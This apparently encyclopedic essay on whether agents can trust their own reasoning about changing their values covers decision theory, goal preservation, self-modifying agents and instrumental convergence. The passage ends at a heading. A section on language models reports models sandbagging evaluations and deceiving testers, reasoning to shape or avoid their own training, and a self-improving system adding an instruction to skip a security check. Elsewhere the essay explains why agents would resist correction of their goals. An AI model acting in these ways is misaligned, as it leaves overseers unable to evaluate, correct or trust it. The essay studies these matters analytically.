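# Self-trust and value revision: can a rational agent rely on its own reasoning about changing its values?

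## Two questions inside the problem of trusting oneself to change one's values

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, an organisation or a machine) ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Most of the theory treats the wants as fixed, but people's wants change, and a computer program with access to its own code could change its wants on purpose. Such an agent needs a standard for judging whether a change in its values, the things it wants for their own sake, would be good, and a way of reasoning about what the change would do. The change may alter both the standard and the reasoning. Philosophers have studied this problem in work on changing desires and self-doubt, and computer scientists in work on self-improving machines.

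Suppose a program manages a forest for the sake of its birds. An engineer offers to rewrite the program so that it predicts storms, pests and fires far better. The rewrite would also change the code that ranks outcomes, and afterwards the program may value timber and give no weight to birds. By its present values the offer looks bad, because a skilled forester with no interest in birds could harm them more than a clumsy one who likes them. If the rewritten program ranked outcomes by timber, it would judge the rewrite to be good. Anyone could predict both verdicts before the rewrite. The new program would reason better, which is some reason to defer to it, but its added skill is in forecasting, and it is not obvious that this skill bears on whether birds matter.

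People get into the same position without an engineer. In *Big Decisions* (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as he thought all his friends had. He had a child, became boring as he had predicted, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit calls him Old Person before the child and New Person after it. Old Person wanted to avoid having New Person's preferences, but New Person seems to approve of having them. On whether he chose rightly, she asks: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

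Deciding only by one's present values has odd results. A post on OUPblog describes a hypothetical one-year pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when the buyer turns 80. A fan who consulted only his present values would pay a high price for it, even though he expects to care little for the place by then. Deciding by one's future values has a different problem, because those values can depend on the choice itself. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join. Someone who chose a country by his later values would therefore judge each country by a different set of values. He could compromise between his present and future values, but he would then have to decide how much weight to give each, and neither set is an impartial basis for that decision.

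### Utility, belief and value

Decision theorists usually describe an agent's wants with a utility function, a rule that takes an outcome and returns a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Often the agent cannot be sure which outcome an action will bring. It then multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the standard theory recommends the action with the highest sum. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), work through the case of a university application. The applicant puts the chance of acceptance at 40 per cent, and assigns 20 to applying and getting in, −10 to applying in vain and 0 to not applying:

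Apply: 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2
Do not apply: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0 = 0

So the applicant should apply. Two different events could reverse this. If a teacher convinces the applicant that the chance of getting in is only 20 per cent, the expected utility of applying falls to −4. If the chance stays at 40 per cent but the applicant comes to want university less, so that getting in is worth 10 instead of 20, it falls to −2. Either way the applicant doesn't apply, and an observer who saw only that could not tell which event had happened. The first event changes only a belief, while the second is a value revision, a change in what the agent wants for its own sake.

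Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish derived preferences from fundamental ones. Someone indifferent between two lottery tickets will prefer the left one after learning that it has won. That preference is new, but it derives from an existing wish for a winning ticket. One can find a fundamental preference by repeatedly asking a person to justify what he wants until he can only reply that he likes one thing more than the other.

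There is a similar distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. The forest program may aim for a firebreak on the western edge this year and drop that goal next year, when it learns that the fires come from the south. Bostrom (2012) observes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns. Learning doesn't routinely give it a reason to change its final goals, and he argues that it will usually have a reason to protect them.

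### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Much of decision theory models the agent as separate from the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems that arise without this assumption and introduces two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, can hold all of it in his mind, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world and made of the same sort of parts, so she can study and improve her own workings. She then has to ask whether an improvement will also change her goals in ways she would not want.

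A self-modification is an action by which an agent changes its own later reasoning, values or decision rule. The successor is whatever agent acts afterwards, which may be the original in rewritten form or a new machine that the original built. *Embedded Agency* treats these two cases as only superficially different. For an agent inside the world, its future self is another part of the environment, so keeping its own goals stable over time is essentially the same task as building a helper that shares them.

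The initial agent decides exactly what the successor will be like, but the successor may be far more intelligent and may have to act in situations the initial agent could not understand. The initial agent may also be unable to spell out exactly what it wants, which would leave it without a complete specification to check the successor against.

### Disputed values and doubtful reasoning

The forest program's predicament raises two questions. The first, the question of the standard, is which values an agent should use to judge a proposed change of values. The second, the question of reliability, is whether an agent's reasoning can justify trust in that same reasoning, or in its successor's. The two often arise together, but either can arise alone.

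A case from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) raises the question of the standard. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes and criticises it. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

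Both men may have reasoned well. The younger correctly predicted that he would change, and the older understands what the document does. If the older man has also learned nothing new about land, peasants or socialism since then, the two agree on all the facts but want different things. Further calculation would not help the wife decide whose wishes should count.

Parfit thinks she is right to refuse, because she made her promise to an earlier self who no longer exists and so cannot release her from it. Beck replies that, on the same view of persons, one self may not bind another by a promise, yet the young man does this when he signs away land that his later self will inherit. The older man has also kept many of the younger one's memories, character traits and projects, so he may have kept some right to release her. Beck's objection matters outside the ethics of promising, because a theory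 that discounts the later self's wishes by treating him as a stranger also weakens the earlier self's claim to dispose of his property.

*Rationality for the Self-Aware* (Christensen, 2021) illustrates the question of reliability with a pilot, Amelia, who is flying an unpressurised plane and wondering whether she has enough fuel to reach Sitka. She reads her instruments, applies a formula she knows, and concludes that she does. Then she sees from the altimeter that she is at 11,000 feet, where there is a high risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's judgment while they feel well. She is in fact unaffected, and her arithmetic is correct. Her values are not in dispute, since all she wants is to arrive.

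Christensen holds that Amelia should still become less confident that she has enough fuel. She cannot argue that the formula shows she has enough, that she got this answer, and that hypoxia has therefore not harmed her thinking, because that argument depends on the arithmetic that hypoxia would probably impair. She has to assess her reliability without relying on that reasoning. A friend on the ground with the same readings and the same evidence about Amelia's altitude could be quite sure of the fuel, but Amelia cannot, because she is acting "as judge in her own case". Other philosophers disagree and would let her keep the confidence that her correct calculation supports.

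Amelia could at least radio her readings to the friend, but an agent that doubts its reasoning as a whole would have to use that reasoning to decide whom to believe. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid said that using reasoning to prove itself reliable is like asking a man whether he is honest. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston gave the most detailed recent account of the difficulty. He argued that nobody can show that a basic source of belief, such as perception, memory or reasoning, is reliable without relying on that source at some point.

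How damaging this circle is remains debatable. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues, with qualifications, that asking a doubtful source about its own reliability is no worse than asking it about anything else. If he is right, the mistake in Reid's example would be trusting a man of doubtful honesty on any subject, including his own honesty. The forest program could then use its own judgment about the rewrite, and that judgment would be about as reliable as its others.

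### Stability without correctness

One might hope to settle the matter by looking for values that survive the agent's own scrutiny. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, when deciding how to rewrite itself or what successor to build, it chooses only designs that resemble it in that respect. This definition comes from *Reflective stability*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI topics.

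The words "in some respect" matter, because an agent can be stable in its aims and unstable in its methods. A satisficer, for example, accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. It would be willing to build another satisficer, but *Reflective stability* points out that it would be equally willing to build a maximiser, which always takes the plan with the highest expected utility, if it expected the maximiser's work to clear the threshold. The satisficer could therefore lose its moderation the first time it rewrites itself, even though it has no preference against moderation.

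A machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips has a stable goal, because building a machine with other goals would ordinarily lead to fewer paperclips. That stability doesn't make paperclips worth having. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, and argues that more or less any level of it could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He imagines machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

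Bostrom borrows a human example from Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes he minds the agony as anyone would, but he is still indifferent to all the Tuesdays after it. If he were offered a pill that removes this indifference, he would decline it, even on a Tuesday, because it would lead him to accept extra pain on other days in return for relief that he does not currently value. Parfit thinks a preference like this is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and says only that the man need not be unintelligent.

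Stability also doesn't determine which of two rival sets of values to adopt. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) is named for the case in which a self-modifying AI could be like X or like X′, and X wants to be X while X′ wants to be X′. The forest program fits this description if the bird-lover would choose to keep caring about birds and the timber-lover about timber.

A person's reasoning can survive their own scrutiny and still be bad. The philosopher Richard Foley counts people as rational when their opinions and methods can withstand their own most severe criticism. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws*, he accepts that a brain in a vat could meet this test even though its opinions are "massively unreliable".

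### Where the problem came from

Self-doubt is the older of the two subjects. Roush (2017), in *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, contrasts Socrates, who doubted that he knew what virtue was but trusted his means of finding out, with Descartes, who doubted a whole faculty, sense perception, and therefore every belief that came from it. The doubt that bears on self-modification is closer to Descartes's, since self-modification can change the faculty itself. Decision theorists were late to study how desires change. According to Strohmaier and Messerli, they assumed for most of the field's history that preferences stay fixed, and some economists still regard preference formation as outside the field's scope.

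The machine version of the problem dates from the 2000s. Bostrom credits two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro with pioneering the study of tendencies that advanced AI systems would share regardless of their final goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute then studied how to design agents that could rewrite themselves and keep their goals. In that work it encountered Löb's theorem, a result in logic that is an obstacle to an agent formally trusting its own proofs.

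The AI researcher Paul Christiano did not think the work was urgent. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he considers a machine that shares our values and estimates every quantity as well as we do. Since the value of a proposed successor is one of those quantities, he argues, the machine would judge it about as well as we would, and people could leave the problem to it. He adds that humans have no axiom of self-trust either, and trust themselves as far as their track record warrants.

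This is a good argument about what to work on first, but it assumes that the machine has the right values and sound judgment, which an agent facing either question cannot take for granted. Reading one's own record also takes memory and inference, so Alston's circle remains, though it is wider. Christiano grants that it is unclear how an agent comes to know that a source is trustworthy, or what that knowledge consists in.

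## Judging a change by the values one already has

The simplest way for an agent to judge a change to its values is by the values it already has. It predicts what it would do after the change, and accepts the change only if it now prefers that future to the one in which its values stay the same. An agent that maximises expected utility judges everything else this way, so it needs no new principle to judge changes to its own values.

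Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and expects that he would murder people if he took it. He thinks that would be bad, so he refuses. He might be glad of the pill afterward, but he has to decide before taking it, when he gives no weight to a murderer's satisfaction. He could still accept a pill that improved his eyesight. Nick Land's version of the murder pill, which also makes the taker more intelligent, is a harder case.

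Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions. He called this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. He expected it because self-modification affects everything an agent does afterwards. A faster algorithm helps for as long as the machine runs, and a small accidental shift in its goals does damage for just as long. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described a machine that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. A machine that foresaw such harm would study its own workings before changing them. It would also write out its goals explicitly, because its future versions will want to modify themselves too and will need to know what to preserve.

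Bostrom calls the same tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to work for its present goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent anyone from changing them. He thinks this reason is, in a sense, more fundamental for software than the reason to survive. A program that can copy itself exactly loses little when someone deletes one copy, provided another copy with the same goals carries on.

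This reason is purely instrumental. The paperclip machine need only care how many paperclips there will be, not what its goals are. If changing its goals would lead to more paperclips, then by the same reasoning it should change them.

### When present values favour a change

Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which that can happen. In one, an agent changes its goals to make an impression on others who can see them. Suppose the paperclip machine wants steel on credit and the supplier expects it to default. The machine could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let the supplier inspect its code. The change has to be real to be convincing, so the machine will pay the bill even if by then it could get away with not paying. Omohundro describes a more threatening version, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent comes to value retribution for its own sake, even when retaliating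 leaves it worse off, and reveals this to anyone who might harm it.

Other agents may also have preferences about an agent's goals, and the agent may have reason to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. An agent may have a goal about its own goals, as when someone wants to become a person motivated by compassion. Finally, storing and processing a utility function takes resources, so an agent may delete a clause that will almost certainly never apply.

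In a footnote, Bostrom describes an agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. It might adopt the goal of helping those agents, because doing so would be evidence that they had done the same for it. He points out that it could get an equivalent result by always acting as if it had that goal. Omohundro describes a machine whose utility is the total time its stored utility function equals zero, so its best plan is to overwrite that function.

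In all of these cases, the agent still judges the change by its present values. The paperclip machine becomes a promise-keeper because it expects the change to produce more paperclips. These cases are exceptions only to the prediction that an agent will keep its goals, so a forecaster has to know the agent's circumstances as well as its goals.

Human cases are less clear-cut. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that such a person may already want to become somebody who cares about another in that way, or may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which bring the change of goals with them. Neither explanation fits Ullmann-Margalit's Old Person very well, since he dreaded what fatherhood would do to him. For his values at the time to favor having a child, he needed some other wish strong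 enough to outweigh the dread.

### Three ways to score a changed future

When Gandhi refuses the pill, he foresees that it would change his behaviour and judges the result by his present wishes. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that goal preservation depends on both. They defined three agents that score the future differently and worked out what each would do if it could rewrite itself at will.

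In their model, time runs in steps. At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation. An action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. (In a parallel version it chooses its next policy, the rule that picks actions in the light of what has happened so far.) A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. The three agents value an action aₜ, taken at step t, as follows:

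Hedonistic: Q(aₜ) = E[uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γ V(hₜ, π)]
Ignorant: Q(aₜ) = E[uₜ(hₜ) + γ V(hₜ, π)]
Realistic: Q(aₜ) = E[uₜ(hₜ) + γ V(hₜ, πₜ₊₁)]

Here hₜ is the history up to and including step t, and E is the expected value given the agent's beliefs. V is the value of all later steps, which the agent calculates by the same rule. π is the policy the agent is now planning with, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy it will actually have at the next step. The hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have adopted by then. The ignorant and realistic agents apply the present function, uₜ, to the whole future, but only the realistic agent accounts for the possibility that a different policy will choose its actions.

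Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips produces 10 a day and will run for 10 days. It can keep its goal, or it can make 10 paperclips today and, in the same action, change its goal to making cakes, which it will then bake for the remaining nine days. With no discounting and one point for each item the relevant goal favours, keeping the goal is worth 10 × 10 = 100 points for all three agents.

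The hedonistic agent scores the switch by the goal it would then have. Even today's paperclips fall under the new goal, and they earn nothing. At 10 cakes a day the switch is worth 0 + 9 × 10 = 90, so the agent keeps its old goal. At 30 cakes a day it is worth 0 + 9 × 30 = 270, and the agent switches. (If the old goal scored today's work, the totals would be 100 and 280, which makes a tie at the lower rate and leaves the choice at the higher rate unchanged.)

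The ignorant agent counts only paperclips, but it assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it changes itself. It therefore expects 100 paperclips whether or not it switches, 10 today and 90 over the next nine days, at either rate of baking. This means it might do either, but if it switches, it will end up with only 10 paperclips.

The realistic agent also counts only paperclips, and it knows it would make none after the switch, so it values the switch at 10 + 0 = 10. It would refuse whether the switch led to 30 cakes a day or a million.

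| Agent | Stay the same | Switch, 10 cakes a day | Switch, 30 cakes a day | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 90 | 270 | Switches only at the higher rate |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | 100 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 100 | 10 | 10 | Never switches |

The hedonistic agent counts a cake under the new goal as equal to a paperclip under the old one, though neither goal sets that exchange rate. It could also do better without baking anything, by adopting a goal that gives every outcome the maximum score of 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is always an optimal policy for such an agent. Scoring 1 at every step gives it a total of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

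Their example is a chess program that types its moves into a text interface and is rewarded for legal moves and for wins. A bug lets it type a command that sets its own utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic program would type the command and then only need to make sure nobody reversed it. A realistic program would not type it, because a program that valued every position equally would win fewer games.

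For realistic agents, the theorem is that every policy the agent adopts will do as well as the original one by the original utility function, u₁. To prove this, suppose that today's policy does as well as possible by u₁. Switching to a policy that would do worse after even one possible observation would lower the agent's expected score, because the model gives every observation some chance of occurring. So tomorrow's policy will also do as well as possible, and the same argument applies to each day after that. The agent can still rewrite itself in ways that don't lower its expected score by u₁, for instance to compute faster.

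Its designers therefore do not need to penalise self-modification, and Omohundro thought such penalties hopeless anyway. He argued that a machine given a revulsion against changing its own code might get round it by building a separate program to do the modified computations.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent starts with a policy that is optimal by u₁, and it knows exactly how each action would change it. Its beliefs and utility functions depend on what happens in the world, not on the record of its modifications. Nobody else can alter the agent. The guarantee also covers only the situations that the agent reaches, so a later policy might be bad in situations that never arise. The chess program could still tamper with the game to make it report wins, because that would change the program's observations and not its utility function. Everitt and colleagues measure performance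 by u₁ throughout and call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological".

### Language models that reason about their own training

If they are right, whether a machine protects its goals depends on how it evaluates its future. Nobody can determine this by inspecting a language model, so researchers have to observe what models do. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's model sometimes underperformed on purpose to avoid losing capabilities, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. The goals that the testers wrote into its instructions significantly influenced how it deceived them.

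A more recent finding is closer to Gandhi's reasoning. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in transcripts from routine tests, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, without prompting, how training on its present actions might shape later models, and took this into account in deciding what to do. It appeared to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. OpenAI describes similar reasoning in one of its internal models during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. In some examples the model avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it asked for its outputs to be excluded from training.

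These observations show a tendency in some systems rather than a law of rationality. Such a law would hold whenever an agent with goals saw a change coming, but GLM-5.3 reasons this way only sometimes. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the tendency developed during reinforcement learning, so a different training process might not have produced it.

There is also evidence that self-modifying systems can fail to keep their standards. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a system that rewrites both a working program and its own procedure for improving that program. Contaminated test tasks led it to add a standing instruction to skip a security check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. This changed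 the system's conduct and perhaps not its ultimate values, but the system still failed to preserve an important requirement.

### Values that approve of themselves

Most people approve of Gandhi's refusal because they share his view of murder. If someone offered a contented murderer a pill that would make him a pacifist, he would refuse it by the same reasoning.

The cake-loving machine would refuse to switch back to paperclips, just as a realistic paperclip machine would have refused to switch to cakes. Suppose the paperclip machine had switched goals and, the next morning, was offered the chance to switch back after that day's baking. At 30 cakes a day, it would expect 270 cakes over the remaining nine days if it stayed as it was, and only 30 if it switched back. The theorem about realistic agents covers both machines. Its proof doesn't depend on what the original utility function rewards,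 so it holds for a function that counts grains of sand as well as for one that promotes human welfare.

If good and bad values are equally likely to pass a test, passing it is no evidence of which kind an agent has. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a one in five chance that a machine's values are good, and then learns that the machine approves of its own values. If the machine was certain to approve whether its values were good or bad, the chance that they are good is still 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2.

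Some sets of preferences fail by their own standard. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better by his own standard. He has a good reason to change his preferences, but he would need some further standard to choose which one to drop. He will settle in New York if he stops preferring Memphis to it, in Chicago if he stops preferring New York to it, and in Memphis if he stops preferring Chicago to it.

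For an agent with consistent but mistaken values, the test makes the mistake permanent. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist if its designers specify its first utility function wrongly and then try to correct it. Designers can't avoid this by building an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people want, if each change really replaces the function. A realistic agent will judge the later functions by its current one, and will prefer to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Everitt and colleagues concede that it helps little for an agent never to corrupt its own goals if its designers gave it bad ones.

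A defender of present values can reply that an agent has nothing else to start from. An agent that defers to a wiser friend does so because its present values give it a reason to listen to wise friends. This seems right about where deliberation has to begin, but it does not show that those values are good or that the agent must protect them all. Some philosophers also hold that giving up a goal is not always irrational.

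### Goals that depend on an outdated picture of the world

An agent may also be unable to judge a change by its present values. Its goals refer to things in its model of the world, and a better model may not contain those things. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of objects and states that a model describes. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its new model may not refer to atoms at all, in which case its old utility function does not apply to anything in the model.

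The forest program could have this trouble even if the engineer's rewrite did not change its goal. The rewrite might improve its forecasts by giving it a model that tracks flows of water, heat and nutrients but has no entry for birds. Telling the program to keep its present values would not help, because it would first have to work out which patterns in those flows are birds.

De Blanc proposes translating the new model, O₁, back into the old one, O₀. The utility function U is defined only on O₀. He looks for a function φ that matches each state of O₁ with a state of O₀, or with several states and a probability for each. The utility of a new state is then the expected value of U over the old states that φ matches with it.

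To find φ, he pairs it with a second function that translates the other way. With a good pair, one can translate a state from either model into the other, predict an action's effect there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as predicting it directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will observe. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and has a computer search for the pair with the smallest total.

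De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It believes the corridor has four places, then discovers that it has five. The search stopped at different answers depending on where it started. The best answer from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle place about evenly between the old second and third. The right end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other place 0, which is what most people would expect. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, the agent might instead stand one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than it had thought.

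The result is harder to defend with a different goal. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left. The same φ would give the new second place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. The agent never held that any place was half as good as another. The 0.5 comes from a rule about matching predictions, and one could understand what the agent wanted and still reject that rule. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and is impractical to compute for large ones.

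Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by defining utility over the history of an agent's actions and observations, which stays the same when the agent's theory of the world changes. De Blanc considers a similar solution, defining utility over observations alone, but finds it unsatisfactory because people build machines to change the world, and observations are only a proxy for that. A forest program that valued bird sightings could keep its goal however much ecological theory changed, but it could also satisfy that goal by playing old footage to its cameras.

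## Whether it is irrational to give up a goal

Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's thesis that certain means, such as staying alive, gathering resources and keeping one's goals, help with almost any final goal, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. Omohundro and Bostrom expect intelligent agents to protect their goals because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal that it keeps. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler accept this but deny that it makes giving up a goal irrational.

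Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button would do it. If he intends to press the button, his means suit his end, however bad the end is. Bostrom intends his thesis to cover every intelligent agent, including the machine that counts sand, so he can appeal only to means-rationality.

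This excludes some natural explanations of why Gandhi should refuse the murder pill. He believes that murder is wrong, which may give him a reason not to become a murderer, but Bostrom's thesis doesn't assume that there are moral truths. Losing a goal might also make a person worse off, but a machine might have no well-being. The only remaining argument for keeping a goal is that doing so is a means to achieving it. Southan and colleagues argue that rationality does not require an agent to take that means.

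### What a goal requires of an agent

Philosophers disagree about what means-rationality requires. Suppose a man intends to catch the six o'clock train and believes that he must leave home by five. On the narrow-scope view, he must then intend to leave by five. On the wide-scope view, he must only avoid having that intention and that belief without also intending to leave by five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* gives three ways to avoid this combination. The man can form the intention to leave by five, stop intending to catch the train, or stop believing that he has to leave by then. Critics object to treating these options as equally rational, and it does seem worse to drop a belief because it is inconvenient than to leave on time.

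The wide-scope view therefore allows the man to give up his goal. The narrow-scope view is stricter while he intends to catch the train. But if he has changed his mind, staying at home is not irrational on either view, because neither requires an agent to pursue a goal it no longer has.

### Marian's blue wall

Southan and colleagues apply this to Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal by the second and never finish the wall. She knows this, but she spends the first day painting and doesn't press the button. She works towards the goal on the first day, and when she does no painting on the second, she no longer has it. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

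They claim only that means-rationality permits Marian to leave the button alone. They grant that it would also be rational for her to press it, since preserving a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it. They also do not predict that machines will abandon their goals.

According to what Southan and colleagues call the delay objection, Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she knows she will not get one unless she presses the button. Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself now of something one will need later, as Marian would if she threw away her brushes on the first evening. But they make an exception when the thing she will lack is the goal itself. She never fails at a goal she still has, because by the time the wall is left unfinished, she no longer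 wants it blue.

The trouble with this answer is that failing isn't the same as being irrational. If rain washes off the paint, Marian fails without having done anything irrational. If she throws away her brushes and a neighbour finishes the wall, she gets what she wanted but has still acted irrationally. Throwing away the brushes is irrational because she wants the wall blue and knows that she needs them. On the first day she treats the button the same way.

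Marian is irrational on the wide-scope view too. She could avoid the forbidden combination by giving up the goal at once, but she keeps it for the rest of the day while intending not to press the button. An agent that could drop a goal at the moment it stopped taking the means would never have that combination. It would be hard to explain why such an agent dropped the goal, since the goal itself gave it a reason not to, but it would have broken no rule about means. The argument of Southan and colleagues seems to work for that agent but not for Marian.

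Their argument also assumes that a person who is irrational at no moment is not irrational at all. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment within it. For example, a writer might never write a book because she puts it off each day, even though no single day's delay matters. If Tenenbaum is right, the lack of an irrational moment would not be enough to show that Marian is rational. His idea would not show that she is irrational either, because the writer wants to finish the book the whole time, while Marian no longer has her goal by the second day.

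### Whether a goal covers the time after one loses it

Much of the dispute depends on what a goal is about. Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her, gives up this goal on Monday night, and declines a friend's cake on Tuesday. If her goal on Monday was never to turn down cake, she could foresee that giving up the goal would lead to a refusal. If it covered only occasions when she still had the goal, Tuesday's refusal doesn't conflict with it.

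Even a goal limited in that way can give an agent a reason to keep it. Suppose the paperclip machine that could switch to baking cakes counts only the paperclips it makes while it has the goal. Keeping the goal is still worth 100 points and switching is worth 10, because the machine makes no paperclips after it switches.

If the machine instead counts failures, meaning days on which it has the goal and makes no paperclips, it is indifferent between keeping the goal and switching, because it expects no failures either way. But a machine that only tried to minimise such failures would behave oddly. If it expected a power cut to stop production for a day, its best plan would be to give up the goal beforehand.

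Some human wants seem to matter only while a person has them. In a discussion of *to what degree do we have goals*, a commenter who wanted peace on earth said they would refuse to press a button that removed this desire, but would press one that removed a craving for heroin and consider the problem solved. The comparison isn't perfect, since a craving usually harms a person's other goals. Still, people who want peace want it for a world that will go on whether or not they still care about it, and Marian's wish for a blue wall is similar.

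Southan and colleagues are right that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to serve a goal it has already lost. But their exception for losing the goal itself fails when the goal is about the future and the agent can foresee the loss. Whether we call the loss irrational also matters little for predicting behaviour. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues scores the whole future by its present goal, so it would press Marian's button to get a blue wall.

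### How strong the reason to keep a goal is

An agent can have a reason to keep its goals and still not act on it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they are likely to pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He is writing about power, but the same point applies to keeping a goal. If Marian had to injure someone to reach the button, she might prefer to give up her goal.

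In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how far an agent whose desires are unknown would tend to preserve them. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her utility for each outcome at random, independently of the others and with no bias towards any outcome. In a single choice between two acts, her desires are as likely to favour one act as the other. A bias towards keeping her desires can appear when she will have another choice to make later.

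Suppose an agent can either keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will lead her to choose *a*. She may care about the change itself, so getting *a* with her old desires and getting *a* with new ones count as different outcomes. Her options are then *a* with new desires, or whichever she likes better of *a* and *b* with her old desires.

Gallow shows that the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her desires. Keeping them leaves her two of the three possible outcomes. When all the utilities come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the one she likes most, so the chance is two in three. If keeping her desires left her nine options instead of two, the chance would be nine in ten. This is because with her present desires she would choose the option that is best by her present standard, whereas with new desires she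 would choose without regard to that standard.

There are exceptions. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and at first she wants only to push the left one as often as possible. Pushing either button makes her want only to push the other. If she gets ten pushes and starts with the left, she will alternate and push the left button five times. To keep her original desire throughout, she would have to push the right button every time, so she would never push the left one.

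The bias also depends on Sia acting later on the desires she has then. Gallow considers agents that can bind themselves to a plan, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Such an agent would have less reason to protect its desires, because it would carry out the plan even if they changed.

Gallow doesn't estimate how often a real agent would face decisions that favour keeping its desires, and he warns that a more likely choice may still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. He also assumes that desires are random only for the sake of argument. Training a machine for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. His result supports a tendency to preserve desires in many simple decisions, which is weaker than a rule that every rational agent must follow.

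### Building a goal that accepts changes

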